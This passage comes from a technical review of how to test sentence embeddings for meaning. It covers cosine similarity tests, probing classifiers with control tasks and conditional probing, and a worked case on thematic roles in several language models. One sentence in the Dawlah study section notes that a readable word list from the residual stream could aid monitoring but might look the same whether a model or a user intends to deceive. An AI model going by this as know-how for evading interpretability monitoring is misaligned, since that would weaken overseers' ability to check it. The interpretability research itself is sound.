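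Mikami and Yanaka also asked the models whether one sentence followed from another. The larger models and LLM-jp-4-8B generally answered correctly on questions with *shika*. So a model can tell "only Taro came" from "Taro did not come" when it answers a question, even though the cosine between its prompted vectors for the two sentences is too high. This is the clearest case here of a model using information despite failing a similarity test for it.

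*Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, by Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), tests whether embeddings reflect how sentences share and combine information. Suppose sentence A is "Emma walked in the park and took photographs" and sentence B is "Emma walked in the park and admired the flowers." Their overlap is that she walked in the park, their union is that she did all three things, and the difference A minus B is roughly that she took photographs. The study tested 16 models on six criteria, using about 192,000 artificial examples. Small Sentence-BERT models did best on several criteria, ahead of much larger language models.

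One criterion shows why that ranking is doubtful. It requires the vector A − B to be closer to the "difference" sentence than to B, by various margins. If A and B have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, then

$$\cos(A-B,\,B) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

This cosine is never positive, so B starts at a disadvantage in every model. It is −0.45 when *c* is 0.6 and −0.16 when *c* is 0.95. A model that gives all sentence pairs high cosines therefore has more trouble meeting a fixed margin, whatever its vectors contain. The smallest Sentence-BERT model met this criterion in 76 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 49 percent, but part of that gap could come from the scale of their cosines. Bansal and colleagues also used encoders to choose the examples for the difference tests, keeping only those where the source sentences had a cosine below 0.25. This could favour models similar to those encoders.

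Figurative phrases can also differ in meaning from the words they contain, as "bite the bullet" has little to do with bullets. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models rated 240 sentences, half of them altered versions such as "eat the bullet". Each sentence was rated from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as how sarcastic it was. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.75 overall. The distances between sentences, calculated from all 40 ratings, agreed less well, at about 0.64. Agreement was generally weaker for idioms and slang than for conventional sentences, and larger Gemma models did not consistently match people better than smaller ones.

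The vectors in this study are lists of the models' answers, not hidden states or embeddings, so the results are evidence about how models judge figurative sentences. It would take a separate test to find out whether their sentence embeddings place "bite the bullet" near "face it bravely".

### A pass-or-fail rule for twenty pairs

A tester can check an embedding for thematic roles with twenty minimal pairs like "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse". Each pair should have its own nouns and verb, and both sentences should be plausible. The tester then paraphrases one sentence from each pair, putting the agent first in ten paraphrases ("The nurse rang up the pilot") and last in the other ten ("The pilot got a phone call from the nurse"), so that matching the order of the nouns gives only ten right answers.

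The same sentences give two scores out of twenty:

- **Direction:** the number of paraphrases that are closer to the sentence they paraphrase than to the swapped one.
- **Weight:** the number of original sentences that are closer to their paraphrase than to the swapped sentence.

The embedding passes each part with 15 or more. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the expected score would be 10, and the probability of passing would be

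$$\sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

A threshold of 14 would raise this to 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

The word-averaging baseline gives a sentence and its swapped version the same embedding, so it always ties on the direction part and scores 0 on the weight part. Random guessing would not produce this pattern. A model's score of 2 on the weight part is therefore better explained by its similarity to the baseline than by bad luck.

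| Direction | Weight | Conclusion for sentences like these |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Roles affect the cosine more than rewording does |
| Pass | Fail | Roles affect the cosine, but not reliably more than rewording does |
| Fail | Fail | The test found no reliable effect of roles on the cosine |

With only twenty pairs, a fail is weak evidence. A model that gets 80 percent of pairs right in the long run would still fail a given part about 20 percent of the time, and one that gets 70 percent right would fail about 58 percent of the time. Trying many layers, on the other hand, makes it easier to pass by chance. If 32 layers gave independent random answers, at least one would pass a given part about 49 percent of the time. Real layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk is still a good reason to choose the layer using other sentences.

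## Training a probe and checking what it shows

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from its vector. It can put heavy weight on a few useful dimensions and ignore the rest, so it can find information that barely affects cosine similarity. This flexibility also means that a probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the language model.

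### The procedure

1. Choose a property with a short list of labels, such as whether the main verb is in the past or present tense.
2. Label several thousand sentences, by hand or with a program that analyses grammar, and keep the labels balanced so that guessing scores 50 percent.
3. Freeze the language model. If its weights could change, training might add the very information that the test is looking for.
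4. Run each sentence through the model and save one vector, always with the same layer and pooling rule.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved vectors.
6. Test the classifier on new sentences whose main verbs never appeared in the training sentences. A stricter test also uses new sentence structures.

The simplest probe is linear. With *h* for the vector, *A* for a table with one row of weights per label, and *b* for one extra number per label, it computes

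$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

With two labels, this is the linear classifier from earlier, except that a constant is added to the weighted total. The classifier picks one label if the result is positive and the other if it isn't.

Suppose the first number in a vector is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the second number does the same for the object. Weights of (2, 0) and a constant of −1 give a total of 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so a linear probe can detect whether the subject is plural. Weights of (2, 2) with the same constant identify sentences where at least one of the two is plural. But no weights can identify the sentences where subject and object are both singular or both plural, for the same reason that no linear classifier could read the agent from the hash code earlier. The same limitation applies to vectors of 768 numbers,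 where the boundary between the labels is a flat surface instead of a straight line.

A probe with a hidden layer, called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, can solve the matching problem. It can compute max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₂) and max(0, *h*₂ − *h*₁) and add them, which gives 0 only when the two numbers match. It can also memorise much more than a probe without a hidden layer.

### Ten properties of sentence vectors

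Researchers had probed sentence vectors before 2018, but *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced tasks that became a popular benchmark. The tasks cover ten properties, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books. The table gives the percentage accuracy of MLP probes on three kinds of vector. The "trained network" is a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, trained to translate English into French. The "untrained network" has the same design but random weights. Both take fixed word vectors as input.

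| What the probe predicts | Word average | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bands | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of the largest phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
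| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

The last six properties have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50 percent. The last column alone is not enough to show that learning to translate taught the network about tense, because the word average does almost as well, even though no main verb from the training sentences reappears in the test. Conneau and colleagues explain that the tense can be inferred from the other verbs, since the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2 percent of the test sentences.

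The word average must score about 50 percent on the test for swapped words because it ignores word order. The untrained network reaches 70.6 percent, so even random weights preserve some information about order. Training adds only three points on this test and nothing on the test for a randomly replaced word. The clearest gains from training are for the largest phrases (10 points), the object's number (7 points) and the order of clauses (7 points).

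A parser produced the tense labels, and when one of the researchers checked 200 of them, only 85 percent were right. A probe can learn the parser's mistakes like any other pattern, so scores near 90 percent probably include credit for reproducing some of them.

### How a probe can learn the task by itself

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that recognises "the" from its vector can memorise that "the" is a determiner, even if the model doesn't represent grammar. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe can identify the input token with high accuracy in a model's first layers. Most words in ordinary test text also occur in the training text, so memorisation alone can produce a high score.

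Alongside part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising. For each distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dogs" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence, for example. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

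They tested vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP's 97.3 percent accuracy is less impressive given that it also learned meaningless tags with 92.8 percent accuracy. Cutting it to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 on the random one, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is commonly used to discourage memorisation, but it didn't help here. The large MLP's selectivity was 4.1 with dropout and 4.5 without it.

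The linear probe reached almost the same accuracy on the same ELMo vectors with a selectivity of 26, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that ELMo contributed only 4.5 points of the accuracy. Selectivity can also be negative. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on in the grammatical tree. In the control version, each word followed one of three rules, chosen at random: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3 percent on the real task and 93.0 percent on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The control score was higher because memorising which of three rules goes with a word is easier than parsing, so the vectors may still contain plenty of grammatical information.

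No probe can beat chance on the random tag of a word it never saw in training. The test sentences for a control task therefore need to use words that appeared in training, and a tester who holds out words for the main test should run the control on a separate split.

### Control accuracy also depends on the vectors

If accuracy on random labels measured only a probe's ability to memorise, the probe should do equally well on them whatever vectors it gets. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by resetting GPT-2's weights to random values. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier and instead adds a trained prefix to the input so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag.

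| Method | GPT-2: real tags | GPT-2: random tags | Reset GPT-2: real tags | Reset GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

The MLP's accuracy on random tags fell by 24 points when the language model's weights were reset to random values, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The two checks also give conflicting results for the prefix method. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, about 20 points, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the reset model it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6 percent), which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

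Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same vectors. Comparing it across layers or models is riskier, because a difference may come from how easily the probe can identify individual words. For example, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 percent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe relied less on word identity. A tester should therefore report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, not only the difference, and add results for an untrained model.

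### Conditional probing

Subtracting a word-only baseline from the probe's score can hide what a vector adds. Take 100 words, each a noun or a verb. Suppose 80 of them always have the same part of speech, while the other 20 can be either, like "walk". A probe given only the words gets the 80 right and gets half of the rest right by guessing, for a score of 90. Suppose a vector records the part of speech only for the 20 ambiguous words. A probe on this vector gets those 20 right and half of the 80 right by guessing, for a score of 60. Subtraction gives −30, even though the vector contains the part-of-speech information that the words alone don't provide.

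Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues whose formula appeared earlier, compares two probes. One receives the baseline vector joined to the vector under test, and the other receives the baseline joined to zeros, so both inputs have the same length. In the example, the first probe could score 100 and the second 90, so the vector would add 10 points. Joining vectors makes the input longer, which increases the risk of overfitting when there are few labelled sentences.

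Subtraction and conditional probing led to different conclusions about part-of-speech information in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. With subtraction, this information seemed to fade in the later layers. With conditional probing, only the part already available from the input vectors faded, and the rest lasted much deeper into the model. In ELMo, switching to conditional probing reduced the first layer's lead over the second from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Conditioning made no difference for named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa.

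### Checks for whole sentences

Control tasks that give words random labels can't be applied directly to properties of whole sentences. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) used a control task for part of speech in six languages. For news topics, they instead compared their models with an untrained recurrent network. In Luganda, some layers of the trained models did worse than the untrained network, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

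One can still design a control for sentences by identifying the shortcut a probe is likely to use and randomising the labels to test for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for hidden states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning, where the position alone could help a probe. One control gave every position its own random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat that control. When probing a sentence vector for whether the subject is singular or plural, the shortcut might be the noun itself, so the control would give each noun form a random label.

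Shuffling labels sentence by sentence is a much weaker check. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as ambition in text. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50 percent in every layer, as expected, since the probes could learn nothing that applied to new text. With the real labels, a probe trained on the average of Llama-3-8B's input vectors reached 87 percent. The probe passed the shuffling check even though most of its success required no processing by the model beyond looking up the words.

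Probes tested on untrained models give mixed results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all four scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a fully randomised BERT. A network with random weights can still preserve information about which words are in a review, and words like "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing probe results with those from randomised networks rather than with chance.

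Classifiers that use only the words in a sentence can be surprisingly accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require, from recall upwards. A classifier based on weighted word counts reached 73 percent accuracy and probes on hidden states reached 90 percent, where chance was 16.7 percent. The word-count score is a better baseline than chance for measuring what the model adds. A harder test uses sentences with misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes on 220 requests written so that their wording pointed to the wrong kind of task. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 60 percent of the requests correctly on all three of the study's scales, compared with 36 to 39 percent for classifiers based on words, short word sequences or sentence embeddings.

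### Holding out words and constructions

A good split removes the shortcut from the test sentences. For *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote 200 sentence pairs in which a word or two changes whether an act is moral, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The pairs fall into four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. A linear probe on OLMo-2 1B was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of its contrasting words with the others. Its accuracy averaged 84.8 percent, nearly as high as on familiar constructions (85.8 percent). The accuracy of a classifier based on word counts fell to 59.8 percent.

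Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model reads moral value from context. The result rules out memorising particular words, but word counts are a weak baseline because they treat "safe" and "innocent" as unrelated. A probe trained on averaged word vectors could generalise from one pleasant word to another without using context. When Conneau and colleagues tested whether classifiers could tell if a sentence's subject was singular or plural, one based on word counts scored 68.9 percent and one based on averaged word vectors scored 82.1. Reblitz-Richardson's probe was near chance on OLMo-2 before the model was trained, but this doesn't show that the trained model uses context, since the untrained model's word vectors were random too.

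Negation makes a sharper split between training and test data, because it keeps the words of a statement but reverses the answer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. If a probe had learned only that certain words belong together, it would label "a sparrow is not a bird" as true. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so the number of topics is less informative than the contrast between models.

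Probes can also find categories that no linguist would recognise. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) trained classifiers on embeddings of sentences grouped into invented grammatical constructions. The classifiers separated the groups so well that, if the constructions had been real, their scores would have counted as confirmation that the model had learned them. The study did not control for sentence length, which may have helped the classifiers.

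### Readable but not used

A probe can pass every check above and still find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

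Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment with the same type of network, replacing them with random starting vectors cut the probe's accuracy on the useless property from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, which was still above chance. In an artificial version, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared in a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" at well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

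Recent studies of language models also find a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read three structural properties of bracket sequences, but removing the directions for two of them hardly affected the model's performance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a stage in Pythia-6.9B's training when a probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural more accurately than the model's predictions reflected it.

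Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models for 12 properties at 19 points in training. At each point they also measured how sensitive the models' word-prediction error was to small changes along the directions the probe used, and subtracted the same measurement for a probe trained on a control task. For several properties, probe performance rose to a plateau while this sensitivity peaked and then declined, a change that the probes alone would not have shown. Sensitivity to small changes is still only indirect evidence that a model uses the information. To establish use, a tester has to change the information and observe what the model does.

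### Reading four possible results

Suppose a tester trains linear probes to predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for four cases with different models and sets of sentences. "Random labels" is the accuracy of a probe trained with an arbitrary label for each noun form and tested on nouns it saw in training. The baseline is the accuracy of the word average or an untrained model, whichever is higher, on the same new sentences as the probe. With 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about two points, so a one-point lead means little.

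| Familiar nouns | Random labels | New nouns and structures | Baseline on new sentences | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 94 | 58 | 57 | The probe mostly memorised nouns. A smaller probe or more varied training sentences might generalise better. |
| 91 | 62 | 89 | 88 | The number is readable, but the baseline explains nearly all of the score. Conditional probing could reveal a small addition. |
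| 93 | 62 | 90 | 71 | The trained model makes the number easier to read than the baselines do, even in new sentences. Whether the model uses it remains open. |
| 55 | 53 | 51 | 50 | This probe cannot read the number. The vector may still hold it in a nonlinear form, or the probe may need more examples. |

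## A worked case: who did what to whom

Researchers have tested thematic roles in more ways than most parts of sentence meaning. The results seem to conflict, but much of the difference probably comes from the tasks the classifiers were given. In a study of older models, classifiers could barely detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. In another study, probes on newer models identified a noun's role almost perfectly.

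### The reversed sentence and the passive paraphrase

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7B) and Persimmon (8B), all trained only to predict words. An earlier version (2024) reported mainly on BERT and GPT-2. All four models date from 2023 or earlier.

Their first experiment used 94 simple sentences about two people, either of whom could plausibly have done the deed. They compared each sentence with four others:

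| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Same roles? | Same structure? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | yes | yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | yes | no |
| The author saved the lawyer | no | yes |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | no | no |

The two middle rows matter most because both reuse the original nouns and verb. If roles affect the distances more than grammar does, the passive paraphrase should be closer to the original than the reversed sentence is.

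The sentence vector was the hidden state of [CLS] in BERT and of the full stop in the other three models. Denning and colleagues standardised every dimension using a large separate collection of sentences, so a few dominant dimensions can't explain the outcome. In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer. They estimated that this would happen with a randomly chosen set of sentences 95 to 100 percent of the time in BERT, 88 to 98 in GPT-2, 87 to 97 in Persimmon and 77 to 91 in Llama 2. These figures are for the last layer, but the main result held across layers, and averaging the tokens' hidden states gave similar results.

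People did the opposite, rating the passive paraphrase as much more similar to the original than the reversed sentence. The 117 participants with usable ratings scored the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. Each person saw only one pair of each type, hidden among unrelated pairs, so that few would guess what the test was about. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms, and the reversed sentence about as dissimilar as the version that changed everything.

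In the models' embeddings, both sentences that reused the original's words were closer to it than either sentence with near-synonyms. Shared words therefore affected similarity most, followed by shared structure. The similarity claim clearly fails here, but the vectors may still contain the roles in a form that hardly affects the cosine.

### Searching the hidden units and the attention heads

The second experiment looked for that information with classifiers. Its sentences describe someone giving something to someone else, in 12 structures, such as:

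- The man gave the woman the milk.
- The woman was given the milk by the man.
- It was the milk that the man gave to the woman.

Each structure also appears with the man and woman swapped. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this makes 1,200 sentences. The structures are varied to keep a classifier from relying on shortcuts. With only actives and passives, for example, it could work out who acted on whom from the order of the nouns and the presence of "by".

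Cosine similarity again reflected structure more than roles. When two sentences differed in two or three grammatical features, no model placed same-role pairs closer together than different-role pairs, and GPT-2 placed them farther apart. When the sentences differed in only one feature, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon placed same-role pairs slightly closer together.

Denning and colleagues subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to decide whether the two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. They trained it on ten sentence structures and tested it on the remaining two. There are 66 ways to leave out two structures, so they trained 66 classifiers for each layer, each on 9,000 pairs, and tested each on 200.

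Many layers beat chance, but mostly with accuracies below 0.6. The best was layer 5 of GPT-2, where the 95 percent interval for average accuracy was 0.594 to 0.667. That layer's accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures were missing from the training data, and in nearly 35 percent of cases it was no better than chance. If the layer had a general code for roles, accuracy should not depend so much on the choice of structures.

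Attention weights gave a better result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the classifier received ten weights per sentence, covering links between the subject, the verb and the two objects. Head 5 in layer 11 reached 0.79. In most structures, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, whichever was the subject. The test needs attention in both directions, so it covered only BERT.

For comparison, 70.3 percent of participants rated a same-role pair as more similar than an opposite-role pair. Denning and colleagues treat this as a human accuracy of 0.703 and conclude that GPT-2's best layer often lagged behind people, while the BERT head did better.

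But these three numbers come from different tasks. A participant counts as correct if one of two ratings is higher than the other, which is easier than judging a single pair in isolation. If people's ratings vary normally, with the same spread for both kinds of pair, then 0.703 on the easier task corresponds to about 0.65 on the classifier's task. GPT-2's best layer is close to that. Unlike the other classifiers, the attention classifier used labels identifying the subject and objects. Its success shows that one head tracks roles when those labels are supplied, but doesn't show that BERT's sentence vector contains the roles.

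### Why comparing two sentences can hide a perfect code

A linear classifier may be unable to compare the roles in two sentences even if it could identify the roles in either sentence alone. Suppose one number in the sentence vector is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Same roles? | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man gives (+1) | Man gives (+1) | yes | 0 |
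| Woman gives (−1) | Woman gives (−1) | yes | 0 |
| Man gives (+1) | Woman gives (−1) | no | +2 |
| Woman gives (−1) | Man gives (+1) | no | −2 |

The same-role pairs are in the middle, with opposite-role pairs on both sides. A threshold at +1 gets the first three rows right and the last one wrong, and no other threshold does better. The classifier scores 75 percent, although a probe on single sentences would score 100.

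This limit doesn't depend on the toy code. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the vectors for one sentence structure with the man and the woman as giver, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the vectors for another structure. Then

$$(A_1 - B_1) + (A_2 - B_2) = (A_1 - B_2) + (A_2 - B_1)$$

The left side adds the two same-role differences, and the right side adds the two opposite-role differences. A linear classifier computes a weighted total for each difference, so the totals for the two same-role pairs must have the same sum as those for the two opposite-role pairs. The classifier therefore can't put both same-role pairs on one side of the threshold and both opposite-role pairs on the other, so it gets at least one of the four wrong, whatever the vectors contain. The same limit applies when the two vectors are joined end to end instead of subtracted.

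Each of the 66 tests consisted of 50 such groups of four pairs. If the sentence with structure *A* always came first, no linear classifier could have scored above 0.75 on any test. If the order was random, the highest possible score would have averaged 0.75.

Denning and colleagues don't say which sentence came first, but their results limit the possibilities. One classifier scored 0.995, and the BERT head averaged 0.79 with joined inputs. Neither score fits a fixed order of structures or a random order, so either the order must have depended on the roles or some other step removed the sign of the difference. For instance, if the man was the giver in the first sentence of every opposite-role pair, those differences would all be +2, and a threshold at +1 would separate them from 0.

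So this limit probably isn't why most layers scored below 0.6, assuming the researchers ordered the pairs the same way throughout. Anyone designing a similar test could still run into it, but labelling single sentences avoids it.

### Near-perfect probes in newer models

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) labelled single sentences by whether a target noun was the agent or the patient. Their probes had to predict the label from the residual streams of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT.

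The sentences came in families of four, like this one for the target "doctor":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | agent | first |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | agent | second |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | patient | first |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | patient | second |

The role here depends on the combination of position and voice (active or passive), and can't be predicted from either alone. As with the hash code earlier, a linear probe given the two as separate numbers could get at most three of the four sentences right. To do better, it needs a vector in which the model has already combined them.

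The main experiment used three noun pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four constructions, for a total of 2,400 sentences per model. The probes read a layer about three quarters of the way through each model.

The study's main question was where in the residual stream the roles are encoded. Earlier in 2026, Gurnee and colleagues had identified a small part of the stream that can be read as a list of words. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. A search finds the words whose directions best reproduce a given hidden state, and Dawlah and colleagues kept up to 16 of them. Such a list might help people monitor what a model is planning, but it could look the same whether the model intends to deceive the user or the user intends to deceive the model.

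The table gives the probes' accuracy at the last token of the sentence. Chance accuracy is 0.5. The "remainder" is what is left after subtracting the readable part, and the random slice has as many dimensions as the readable part.

| Model | Full stream | Remainder | Random slice | Readable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |
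| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |

Removing the readable part leaves nearly all the role information that a linear probe can use, and a probe gets slightly less of it from the readable part than from a random slice. More flexible probes didn't change this, including a quadratic one that could in principle read roles stored as products, as in the tensor product. The list of words, like a word average, is therefore a poor guide to who did what.

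Probes also identified the roles more accurately than some of the models did when asked directly. On questions such as "Who treated someone?", Qwen3.6-27B favoured the right noun 79 percent of the time and Gemma-3-12B 88 percent, compared with 99 percent for Gemma-3-27B-IT.

However, Gemma-3-27B-IT seems to need the readable part for those answers, even though a probe can hardly extract the role from it. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the readable part's ten strongest directions at the target noun's token, the model's accuracy on role questions fell from 0.990 to 0.740, while its accuracy on a task about the nouns' professions stayed at 0.920. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

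They also pushed the hidden states along a fitted role direction. In the two Gemma models, this shifted the answer towards one noun or the other, but it changed the contrast between sentences with opposite roles no more than control pushes did. A separate check of the edits' strength failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

### What happens with new nouns

The near-perfect scores come from probes that Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. When they trained a probe on two of the noun pairs and tested it on the third, its accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283, well below chance.

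We can expect the probe to fail here because the last token's vector describes the whole sentence. The probe has learned, for example, what that vector looks like when the doctor is the agent. Nothing in "the driver helped the passenger" indicates which of the two is the target, so the probe has no basis for an answer. That would explain a score near 0.5, but not the score of 0.283, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the way they set up the probes.

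The target noun's own token is a fairer place to test new nouns, because the probe there has to decide whether that word is the agent. At that token, probes on the full residual stream had accuracies of 0.594, 0.644 and 0.601 for the three models, which is above chance but far below 0.98. In Qwen3.6-27B, a random slice of the stream gave better accuracy than the whole stream (0.713 against 0.594), so the full-stream probe may have overfitted to the nouns in its training set. This would be hard to avoid with only two training pairs, and a probe trained on fifty might do much better.

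Set side by side, the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Denning and colleagues | Dawlah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | From 2018 to 2023, up to 8B parameters | From 2025 and 2026, 12B to 27B |
| Vector | [CLS] or the full stop | Last token, or the noun's own |
| Question | Do these two sentences have the same roles? | Is this noun the agent? |
| What is new in the main test | Two sentence structures | Neither the nouns nor, apparently, the constructions |
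| Accuracy | Mostly below 0.6 | 0.975 to 0.989 |

Model size may be part of the explanation, but Denning and colleagues saw no improvement from GPT-2 Small to models about sixty times larger. The choice of token doesn't explain much either, since both studies' main results for left-to-right models come from the end of the sentence.

The difficulty of the classifier's task seems more important. For a single noun pair, the newer study has only 16 combinations of construction, role and position. If the last token's vector identifies the combination, a probe could learn the right label for each one without any general notion of an agent. A control task with random labels for the 16 combinations, like those used to measure selectivity, would show how easily a probe can memorize them. The older study's classifiers had to cover 50 sets of nouns at once and handle unfamiliar structures. Probes on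 the newer models also scored about 0.6 when they had to handle unfamiliar nouns.

The most direct test would be to train single-sentence probes for all seven models on the older study's 1,200 sentences, holding out both nouns and structures. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that roles are very easy to read from newer models' embeddings within familiar sentences. Neither study shows an encoding of roles that works equally well across nouns and structures.

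### Do roles come from learning to predict words?

A probe can show that a model learned about roles from word prediction only if the probe didn't learn them itself. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, addressed this by training four small transformers on Wikipedia text and comparing them with untrained copies. The largest had 57 million parameters, not counting the lookup table.

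Their task is to answer questions about ordinary sentences. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and "Who took a walk?", the system has to mark "the dog" as the answer. Two linear scores for each token predict where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Condition | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
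|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Trained transformer, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Trained transformer, further trained on the task | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, learning to predict words accounts for 18.6 points, and further training on the task adds 21.1. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that roles emerge partly from word prediction.

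The token vectors in the "frozen" models' lookup table could still change, because the models had never seen the marker that separates the question from the sentence. In a stricter version, only the vector for that marker could change. The trained transformers' lead then shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and it disappeared in the two smallest. So most of the original lead depended on adjusting the word vectors to suit the trained transformer. The remaining lead is small but statistically reliable.

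Even that remainder may not be entirely about roles. A question that starts with "who" calls for a person or an animal, and in ordinary text there is often only one candidate. Denning and colleagues object to earlier role tests based on natural text for a similar reason, so they used sentences in which either noun could be the agent.

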